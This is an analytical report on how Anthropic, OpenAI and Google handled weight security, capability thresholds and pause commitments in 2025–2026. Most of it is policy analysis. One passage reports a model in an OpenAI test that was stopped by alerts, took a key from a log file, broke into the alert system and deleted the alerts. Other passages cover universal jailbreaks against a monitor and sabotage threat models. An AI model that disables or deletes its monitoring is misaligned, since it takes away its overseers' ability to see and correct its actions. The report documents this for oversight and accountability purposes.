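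The decision on Sonnet 4 was less clear-cut. The model scored above 0.50 on both virology tasks, so neither ruled out ASL-3. Anthropic kept it at ASL-2 mainly because it did much worse than Opus 4 in the planning trial and because Deloitte found it similar to Sonnet 3.7. But the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the one Anthropic launched.

The other threshold that could trigger ASL-3 security, for AI research capability, was not a factor. All the Anthropic researchers in an internal survey agreed that Opus 4 could not do an entry-level researcher's job.

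Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous abilities, wrote up the results, including the scores of every version of the model it had tested, and another internal team criticised the write-up. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision, which did not require certainty. According to Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months later, even after a large randomised trial.

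### How the security controls work

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the most important of more than 100 new security controls, which help protect the model's weights from theft. To steal the weights, a criminal group, for example, would have to break into a device or server, get from there to the systems that hold the weights, and then copy the files out without anyone stopping it.

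An attacker might start by emailing an infected file to an engineer. Anthropic's staff devices run only software the company has approved, which blocks unfamiliar programs, including new malware that ordinary antivirus software might not recognise. Anthropic claims only that this and its detection software stop less sophisticated malware. A better attacker might tamper with an approved program or with Anthropic's own code. For its most sensitive code, Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews, cryptographic signatures that show who made each change, and a named team responsible for each critical part. It uses Claude to help review routine changes so that engineers don't slow down much.

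An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. If the group still gets hold of an engineer's account, that account alone is therefore much less likely to be enough. The thief would need to deceive or recruit the second person, and would leave a record of the request. These controls protect less well against an employee with a plausible reason for access, because the second person may approve a request that looks like normal work.

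Next the group has to get the files out. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, a control it considered more unusual and experimental than the others. The limit works because model weights are so large. Copying a one-terabyte model would take about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but nearly 12 days at a megabyte per second. An attacker who has taken over the server can't speed up the transfer without also defeating the equipment that enforces the limit. The delay gives security staff time to notice the transfer and block it.

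A thief can still hide some stolen data in the normal traffic of a popular AI service. If that traffic runs to several hundred gigabytes a day, the thief could take a terabyte within days. In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary and expected that it would take time to get them low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. The limits were its most distinctive control, and at launch they were not yet as strong as it meant them to be. They had already helped Anthropic detect and respond to attacks, because it had to trace how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic also saw the limits as practice for a time when it might have to keep weights on a network with no outside connection.

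Monitoring covers all of these stages. Anthropic collects security records in one place, runs automatic checks for unusual activity, and watches access to the weights in particular. Its plans for ASL-3 also included fake model weights as traps, since no employee would have a good reason to open them.

The standard called for roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related jobs. Anthropic reported 5.2%, down from its figure of around 8% in May 2024, so security hiring had apparently not kept up with the company's growth. Anthropic also said it still needed to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Such exceptions are normal in a large organisation, but an attacker needs only one useful exception, and outsiders don't know how many there were.

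### Why early preparation made a delay unnecessary

Anthropic had started much of this work long before it tested Opus 4. It was already discussing two-person approval in July 2023. In October 2024, seven months before the launch, Anthropic published a list of planned ASL-3 controls and said many were already in place. The list included two-person approval, approved software on staff devices, central security records and decoys. It did not include limits on outbound data, so Anthropic probably settled on those later.

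Claude Sonnet 3.7, launched in February 2025, was far enough below the weapons threshold to stay at ASL-2, but it had improved on some of the biology tests. After the launch, Anthropic decided to give its next top model the stronger protections whether or not tests showed that it needed them. Anthropic said it wanted to be able to apply the protections before a model required them, and that it expected their first version to need a lot of fixing. It also tested its new misuse classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 by offering outside researchers rewards for getting past them.

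Anthropic avoided a security delay by doing the security work while it was still developing Claude Opus 4. A developer that waits for a bad test result before starting that work can end up with a finished model and months of work left. Anthropic's rules for that case included pausing the training of equally capable models. When Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, it judged that those protections were ready, and its policy allowed it to launch.

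This is a good explanation for the lack of a delay, but it doesn't prove there wasn't one, since a company can move an internal date without telling anyone. Karnofsky later wrote that the policy had prompted a concerted company-wide effort on ASL-3 security. Some of the people involved might otherwise have worked on releasing models faster. Anthropic has not said how much time it lost to this work.

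Outsiders also don't know exactly when Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, so they can't check whether the security was ready then or only by launch day. Anthropic tested several versions of the model during training, and its policy applied ASL-3 security to storing and training a model as well as launching it. The date also matters because Anthropic changed the security standard between that conclusion and the launch, or very close to that period.

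### The change eight days before launch

Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly excluded from the threats its ASL-3 Security Standard covers were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. That day, Anthropic amended a footnote in version 2.2 to exclude every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated insider".

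That second term covers more people than it seems to. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. Skill has nothing to do with it. A "basic insider" has no such access and can't request it. After the change, the attackers divided as follows:

| Anthropic aimed to stop | Anthropic did not aim to stop |
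|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | States that target Anthropic specifically |
| Corporate espionage teams | About ten other groups with state-level resources |
| State attacks that use broad, untargeted methods | Insiders working for a state |
| Insiders with no route to weight-processing systems | Insiders who have access to those systems or can request it |

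ASL-3 was now weaker in this respect than RAND's SL3, which covers an employee with real access. The change also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's two-person approval system, which is mostly a check on the employees Anthropic had just excluded from the standard. Anthropic kept that control but no longer promised that it would be good enough to stop them.

Anthropic called the change a minor revision and gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that require ASL-3 security. The weapons threshold is about many people getting access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that reliably gets past its safeguards, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they did not change the risk much. The other threshold covers a model that could do an entry-level AI researcher's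 job. Anthropic said the main danger there was that the model itself might sabotage the company's work, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights.

The weapons argument is partly persuasive. A jailbreak shared online can reach thousands of people, whereas a thief who keeps the weights private gives access to very few. But a thief could also publish the weights, and Anthropic couldn't fix that the way it can fix a jailbreak. The argument about AI research is harder to follow, because if weight theft hardly matters at that threshold, it isn't clear why the same policy requires stronger weight security there.

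The day after the launch, Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accused the company in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". He approved of the new protections but doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes weights. If the term covers every way of working with a model except a tightly restricted interface, a large share of the technical staff might have access to such a system.

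Greenblatt also thought that the change could weaken protection against outsiders. Criminal groups commonly break into companies by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic isn't secure against what an employee could do, it may not be secure against a criminal using that employee's login, even though the standard still covered criminals. Staff would also find it harder to hold the company to its promise. An engineer can judge security fairly well by asking how hard it would be to steal the weights personally, but this test is little help if the company no longer claims to stop employees from doing so.

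Greenblatt disagreed with both of Anthropic's reasons. He argued that someone might steal a model because it is valuable and then let it spread, and that a less careful developer could use a stolen model that can do AI research to speed up its own work. ASL-3 security had to be enough for every model up to the next threshold, which for AI research was a dramatic acceleration of the whole field. Greenblatt thought it was much too weak to protect all of those models.

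The most serious charge was that Anthropic might have broken its own policy before changing it. When it found that it could not clear Opus 4, its security may have met the new standard but not the old one. Greenblatt presented this as a suspicion and suggested ways Anthropic could have complied. It might have used stronger temporary measures until the change took effect, or it might have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after 14 May, though that would have left at most eight days before launch. Greenblatt also said that weaker security for Opus 4 was not a very big deal in itself, and that most other developers had worse policies.

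Anthropic had also dropped a 2023 promise to define ASL-4, the next standard up, by the time it reached ASL-3. On launch day, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that it had not done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic later pointed out that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but Lovely noted that it lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised. Anthropic had disclosed in its March 2025 change log that it was dropping the commitment, so the launch broke no rule then in force. Under the 2023 policy, though, Anthropic would have had more to finish before it could train a model like Opus 4.

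### Could a cloud provider take the weights?

In November 2025, the argument moved from Anthropic's own staff to the companies that host its models. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that the company was exposed to theft by its cloud providers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at its cloud providers.
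2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude from many of their data centres, so copies of the weights are on machines that these companies control.
3. A senior executive at one of them could order a team to take the weights. The team could alter access records, or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine of its choice.
4. It is extremely hard to stop someone with unlimited physical access to a machine from reading what is in its memory.

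If all four points are right, Anthropic was not protected against an attacker it had promised to stop. Habryka did not think the arrangement was especially reckless. He estimated about a 6% chance that, in the next year, any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk. His larger concern was whether Anthropic's written commitments could be relied on.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but he would not discuss particular partners. His reply is consistent with the activation report, where Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and records of who gets access. But the partner operates many of these controls, so they should work well against a rogue technician and much less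 well if the partner's management orders the theft. According to Habryka, Clinton said in a later email that the 14 May change dealt with the concern.

Karnofsky, too, said that people at a cloud provider could be insiders, and that the 14 May change had put the sophisticated ones out of scope. He cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose definition of an insider seemed to support this view. He also doubted that executives would approve such a theft. He said the main worry at this level of capability was terrorists, whom Anthropic could largely keep out by stopping opportunistic attackers.

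Habryka thought this used "insider" too broadly. Anthropic's list uses the term "internal employees", and everyone he had asked took insiders to be people who work at Anthropic. He guessed that the exclusion covered 50 to 100 people under this narrow definition and 2,000 to 3,000 under the broad one. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

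That reply showed that they had been talking about different things. The footnote refers to access to systems that process weights. Karnofsky had taken it to mean authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not know why Anthropic had worded it differently. A data-centre technician may be able to reach the machine without having permission to touch the model on it. Depending on the reading, Anthropic had promised to stop quite different people:

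| Person | Footnote taken literally, with cloud staff as insiders | Habryka's reading | Karnofsky's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employee with no route to the weights | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic researcher with authorised access to the weights | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cloud technician who can reach the machines but has no authorised access to the weights | Not covered | Covered, if working for an espionage team | Covered |
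| Cloud employee with authorised access to the weights | Not covered | Covered, if working for an espionage team | Not covered |

Once Karnofsky had explained this, the two agreed that Anthropic had promised to stop the technician, but they disagreed about whether it could. Karnofsky had the impression that it could, but did not know all the details of how the company had checked its partners' security and was not responsible for the decision. Habryka still thought it unlikely. Settling this would take an inspection of the providers' data centres, or at least a detailed account of how Anthropic protects a model on machines it doesn't own. Clinton's assurance provides neither, though Anthropic may have good reasons not to publish details of its defences.

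Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

### Two ideas of ASL-3 security inside Anthropic

Outsiders were unsure what Anthropic had promised, and in February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that people at the company had also disagreed about what ASL-3 security was supposed to achieve.

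Some believed that even a skilled technical employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights. Karnofsky thought this was unrealistic in the time the company had. Others believed Anthropic was not trying to stop sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky considered this narrower goal achievable but not very ambitious, and thought Anthropic would probably have met it even without its limits on outbound data.

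Karnofsky still thought the limits were a reasonable bet. But the focus on them, and on protecting model weights in general, may have taken effort away from the many small, dull improvements that protect a company against all kinds of attack. If so, Anthropic didn't need the control it presented as its most distinctive to meet the easier version of its standard, and would have needed more than that control to meet the harder version.

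This account makes Greenblatt's suspicion more plausible. Before 14 May, Anthropic had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for states, so the harder goal was closer to what the policy said. Anthropic did have some room, since it had promised to be "highly protected" against most attackers, not to make theft impossible. But if it could not have stopped employees with authorised access by May 2025, it could not have met the old standard on time through early preparation alone. It would have needed strong temporary measures, a delay or a different standard. Anthropic changed the standard, although protecting the launch date is not among the reasons given in its own statements or in Karnofsky's account.

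## What did OpenAI and Google do when models first reached their thresholds?

Between June 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI launched the first models that it treated as High capability in biology and in cybersecurity, and several of Google's Gemini models set off the company's early warnings. No public evidence shows that either company delayed a launch because it could not protect a model's weights from theft. OpenAI publicly postponed one launch, but it planned to give away that model's weights. Both companies described their weight security too vaguely for outsiders to tell how close either came to needing a delay.

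### OpenAI's first High model in biology

OpenAI gave the first warning in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025. The company expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology, meaning they could give people with basic training meaningful help in making biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI had already put early versions of its new safeguards on models below the threshold, such as o3, and used the experience to fix problems in its software and its human reviews. In a footnote, it said a High rating could mean "delaying a release", limiting who could use the model, or turning off features.

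On 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its users, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The model did no better than its predecessors at solving problems in virology experiments, but it correctly answered four of ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Outside experts thought it could condense days of research into minutes, but they found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

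OpenAI made its decision because its previous models were already close to the threshold, and it thought several small improvements could together push a model past it. Anthropic had made a similar precautionary decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

The decision also made weight security more important. OpenAI could previously argue that its models were safe because they weren't capable enough to help much with a biological weapon. For ChatGPT agent, it relied on safeguards to stop users from getting that help, and anyone who stole the weights could avoid most of those safeguards.

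OpenAI described how it protected the weights in one short passage, listing access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring, and teams that detect attacks, study likely attackers and watch for insider threats. It had published essentially the same list in June. Elsewhere it mentioned extra controls on the "helpful-only" version of the model, which would be especially useful to a thief because it lacks the training to refuse dangerous requests.

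As in its framework, OpenAI didn't say which attackers these controls should stop, and it gave outsiders much less to check than Anthropic had in May. The framework requires the controls during development, but OpenAI published its description on launch day, so the description doesn't show whether the controls were ready while OpenAI was training the model.

OpenAI has not said that any of this work delayed the launch. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes June 2025 as a time when the framework guided the company through a change in capabilities. It mentions stronger safeguards, more testing, outside experts and additional security controls, but no pause. In August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High in biology too, and the rating soon became routine for its new models.

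### The open-weight model OpenAI postponed

During the same summer, OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight language model, which anyone would be able to download. It had announced the model on 31 March 2025 as its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the first postponement, in June, was because an unexpected technical breakthrough needed more time. According to the French AI news site ActuIA, that delay was unrelated to safety.

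The second came on about 12 July, days before the planned launch. Altman said that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and look again at high-risk areas, and that he did not know how long this would take. He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were public. It released the model as gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

The delay was over misuse, although ActuIA gives the reason as "security". OpenAI was about to publish the files a thief would want, so theft could not have been the main concern. A thief who broke in during the delay would have gained a few weeks' head start or, if the tests had gone badly, a model that OpenAI might have decided not to publish.

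The three-week delay made sense because OpenAI could not reverse the release. It could fix weaknesses in ChatGPT agent after launch, but it had to find out how dangerous an altered version of this model could be before publishing it.

Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. Aidan Clark, who led the project, said the team wanted to be proud of the model in every respect, which suggests quality mattered too. The model also faced growing competition from open-weight models by Mistral, DeepSeek and others.

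### OpenAI's first High model in cybersecurity

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explained that past cyberattacks causing severe harm had all required three skills, and OpenAI tested each one separately.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex |
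|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional hacking puzzles | About the same as its predecessor | – |
| Working consistently | Attacks on known types of web software | 90% | 87% |
| Carrying out a whole attack | Simulated company networks | 80% of scenarios | 53% of scenarios |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to meet OpenAI's mark on all three of these tests. That didn't prove it had reached the High threshold, because the simulated networks were easier to attack than a well-defended real one, and the model passed a scenario if it succeeded once in 16 attempts. The security firm Irregular also tested the model, which completed none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes GPT-5.3-Codex as "materially similar" to its predecessors.

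In one of OpenAI's tests, the model set off so many alerts during a simulated attack that the system stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI had not intended this route to exist. After OpenAI closed it, the model kept trying similar methods without success. The model was attacking a practice network as instructed, so this was not an escape. But a model that can do this might also be able to disable the monitoring in its own test environment.

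OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reuses the ChatGPT agent text on weight security almost word for word, and still refers to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent". OpenAI also repeated that its security spending grows with the power of its models. It had told outsiders almost nothing new about weight security in nearly seven months, even after a High rating in a second category, though it may well have improved its controls in that time.

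OpenAI did not announce a delay for GPT-5.3-Codex either. It launched the model in its own coding product first and left API access for later, without giving a reason in the system card. It also required people who often used the model's riskier hacking abilities to verify their identity.

OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite known weaknesses in its misuse safeguards. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks that would get past one of its monitors, and found six that worked completely. The UK AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. OpenAI said it would fix the six, but decided they were not serious enough to delay the launch because it had other layers of protection. It had been stricter with ChatGPT agent, reporting on launch day that it had patched all seven universal attacks the institute had found.

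In March, OpenAI extended the High cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them.

### Did OpenAI launch GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards?

Within days of the launch, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

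The Midas Project complained that OpenAI didn't appear to have put in place the misalignment safeguards its framework requires before large-scale internal use of a High cyber model. The complaint wasn't about weight theft.

OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

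The critics' reading fits the wording of OpenAI's rule better. The rule ties the safeguards to High cyber capability, and OpenAI conceded that it could be read that way. The company may always have meant something narrower, but it published that narrower reading on the day it launched the first model to which the rule might apply. As the Midas Project argued, OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the launch.

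OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. For long-range autonomy, it relied on the model not having shown the ability, though it admitted that it had no robust test for it and was using substitutes. Some of its own evidence suggested otherwise. US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI itself wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". If OpenAI had applied the "cannot rule out" standard to both abilities, it would have struggled to avoid the requirement.

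If the requirement did apply, OpenAI had probably not met it. The company monitored internal use of the model only by checking its activity afterwards, and acknowledged that this could not prevent harm in the way a formal safeguards report would require.

The danger was probably modest. OpenAI's monitoring suggested the model had little tendency to act against its developers, and outside testers at Apollo Research found low rates of deceptive behaviour. Irregular's tests also suggested it would have struggled to carry out a long attack. These are good reasons to think the launch was not reckless, but they don't show that OpenAI followed its rule.

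The law allows fines that could run into millions of dollars. When Nolan asked about the complaint, the California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

A similar complaint about a later model would have to be based on the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI named as its SB 53 framework in May. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Encode and the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to have reached the Critical threshold. The attack doesn't show who read the framework correctly in February, but it was the kind of event that misalignment safeguards should help prevent.

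### Gemini models and Google's early warnings

Google did not ultimately judge any model to be at a critical capability level in this period, but several came close. Google sets alerts below each critical level, and when a model reaches one, specialists assess how close it is to the critical level.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) covers the first of these alerts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google concluded that neither had reached the critical level. Deep Think also reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google could not at first rule out that it had reached the critical level there too, but concluded after later analysis that it had not.

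This is the closest Google came to Anthropic's position with Claude Opus 4. In the November report, Google says it treats a model in this position as possibly dangerous and will "mitigate accordingly". But it doesn't say how long the doubt about Deep Think lasted, how well it protected the weights during that time, or whether the doubt delayed the release. Without those facts, it is unclear whether the weapons threshold affected Google's plans.

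Gemini 3 Pro reached the cyber alert as well. It solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It then solved none of 13 new challenges that simulated complete attacks, so Google judged it to be below the critical level. A later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the cyber alert but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' policy documents.

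Deep Think set off the weapons alert but Gemini 3 Pro did not, although it matched or beat Deep Think on Google's biology benchmarks. Between the two models, Google had switched from looking mainly at what a model can do to trying to estimate how much harm it would add in the real world. The new method may well be better, since expert testers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time and rarely gave an attacker enough detail to act on. But outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between the two results comes from the change in method.

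Google's framework uses RAND's security levels, but its November report doesn't state which level Gemini 3 Pro, its best model, met. The report lists measures such as access management, physical security and threat detection, and says that Google has several tiers of protection for different risks, but doesn't identify the tier this model received. The omission didn't break Google's framework, which recommends specific security levels only for models that reach a critical capability level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that reaching one would also have required a formal review of the safety case before an outside launch.

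*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, notes that the recommended level for misuse risks was also lower until that month.

Google, by contrast, first released Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of trusted cyber defenders. They got the model without its cyber guardrails through Google's Fairwind Program around 1 October 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Developers, businesses and consumers would have to wait (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*).

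Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats this trusted access as one of the company's mitigations, alongside model training, safeguards during use, and action against abusive accounts. A staged release like this keeps dangerous abilities away from most users for a while, but it doesn't show how well Google protects the model's weights.

### What moved, and why

None of these cases is a known delay over weight security or containment. The table applies the four-part test to each one, and "none known" means the company has not disclosed a delay.

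| Case | What waited | For how long | Who decided | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, June 2025 | Launch | Until July | OpenAI | A technical breakthrough |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Launch | About three weeks | OpenAI | Safety testing before an irreversible release |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | None known | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 2025 | None known | – | – | – |
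| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | None known | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | API access | No date in the system card | OpenAI | None in the system card |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Access for most users | "Later" | Google | Trusted cyber defenders first |

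## Why did Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because it expected to build models that needed protection from state-backed thieves before it could provide that protection, and it did not want to stop alone while its rivals continued. It kept its existing security, turned the harder requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, and promised to delay only in two fairly unusual situations. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the old promise had started to do harm. Some of the sharpest critics agree that Anthropic could not have kept the promise, and blame the company for making it.

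### What Anthropic dropped and what it kept

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops that commitment, the rules for pausing pretraining, and the ASL-4 security standard, which Anthropic had never fully defined. Anthropic now lists separately what it plans to do regardless of other companies and what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low.

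| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Precautions against opportunistic theft, and safeguards that are hard to get past |
| Helping expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
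| Models with enough access and skill to sabotage important work | Report on the models, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the models will not do it |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Ambitious security research, full records of AI development, alignment tests, outside review | Roughly SL4, plus protection against every insider |

The two lists differ most on weight security. For a model that can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to stop even a malicious chief executive. Its own ASL-3 standard doesn't cover an ordinary researcher with access to the weights. Anthropic promises to carry out "moonshot" security research projects, but not to reach any particular level of security.

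The recommended level of security also depends on politics. Anthropic wants developers to defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are not part of a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Members of the regime would not have to guard against theft by each other, so a treaty could lower the level of security a developer needs.

Anthropic also dropped its promise to keep assessing cyberattack abilities and removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds. It gave no reason for either change. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect these risks to cause a catastrophe. Dropping the cyber commitment left Anthropic's main safety policy with no cyber threshold in the year that OpenAI reported a model might be reaching the Critical level in that area.

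In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish more. Every three to six months it will issue a Risk Report, which will cover some models that only its own staff use. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals and grade itself on them. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because rivals' models are also dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

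### When Anthropic would still delay

The two remaining promises to delay are in an appendix to version 3.0. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

- **Anthropic is ahead:** it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay training and launches until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
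- **Every competitor is careful:** Anthropic has strong evidence that all the others with such models can make that argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the more likely case in which at least one close competitor is careless. A model that could help create a new biological weapon but not automate AI research would not trigger a delay either, although Anthropic recommends SL4 for it. If a competitor adopts a better protection at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it, but may keep training in the meantime. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to do what it has promised to do alone.

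Anthropic has no separate rule for containment. A model escaping from its test environment would not by itself require a delay.

### What versions 3.1 to 3.4 changed

Some readers took version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would pause only in the situations listed. In version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment in other cases too. Anthropic said this had already been true and it was only clarifying the point. That is correct, since a company can always choose to stop its own work. But the new sentence allows a pause without requiring one, and doesn't specify what would lead to a pause or how long it would last.

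Version 3.2, later in April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new weapons. A model now crosses that threshold if a well-funded team could use it instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred or so leading specialists.

In version 3.4, effective 8 July, Anthropic redefined the threshold for automating AI research, on which both promises to delay depend. A model crosses it in either of two ways:

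1. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times their cost.
2. AI progress doubles compared with its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must plausibly be a major cause, and further acceleration must look likely.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test. If more computing power and better algorithms normally make AI training nine times more effective each year, doubling that rate would fit two years' growth into one, making training 81 times more effective. Anthropic also says the second test is not met if AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere and keep overall progress steady. The company could therefore rely heavily on AI to do its research for some time before either promise to delay applied.

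Fewer employees can now check Anthropic's reasoning in full. The company had promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance, but now promises to share them with at least 200. It said some of the material was too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. This is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it weakens one of the checks Anthropic offered in place of the pause.

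### Karnofsky's case against the old rule

Karnofsky published his reasons on the day of the change and stressed that they were not Anthropic's. In 2023, he had worked with METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He had been pushing Anthropic to revise its policy since February 2025.

Karnofsky's argument starts with the risk that models could be stolen. The old policy's next thresholds covered models that could substantially help a state develop weapons or dramatically speed up AI research. People generally understood that Anthropic would have to protect such models from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing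 security so far above other work that the effect would be similar.

Karnofsky and Anthropic both cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". But Anthropic now recommends roughly SL4 for these thresholds, so the quotation is better evidence about later, more powerful models than about the next ones. SL4 would still be a large step up from ASL-3, and Karnofsky may well be right that two years was too short, though outsiders have little evidence to check that judgement against.

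Karnofsky did not expect a long pause by Anthropic to persuade other companies to stop, a result that might have justified it. Some were not far behind, and he thought they would treat the pause as an opportunity and find it easier to raise money and hire. He also thought that a company leading the race is in a better position to propose an agreement to stop than one that has dropped out.

Karnofsky doubted that governments would respond either, because Anthropic may lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before it can show that the model is dangerous. He called this period a "grey zone". A company that paused early in it would have little evidence of danger, and he feared that it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

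The promise also affected how staff judged their own models. If they found a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, Anthropic would have to pause or slow down, at great cost and, in Karnofsky's view, for little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were less capable, or protections closer to ready, than they might be. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

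On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case about the risk of misalignment, but not pause, because ASL-3 security was already in place. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and dropped the threshold two weeks later. There is no sign that pressure decided the outcome, but pressure could easily influence a decision this subjective.

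The same problem would affect any rule with serious consequences. Anthropic could have reduced the problem by having outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky supports outside review, but says it is still experimental and that few organisations have both the expertise and the independence to do it. The new policy requires outside review only if a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it.

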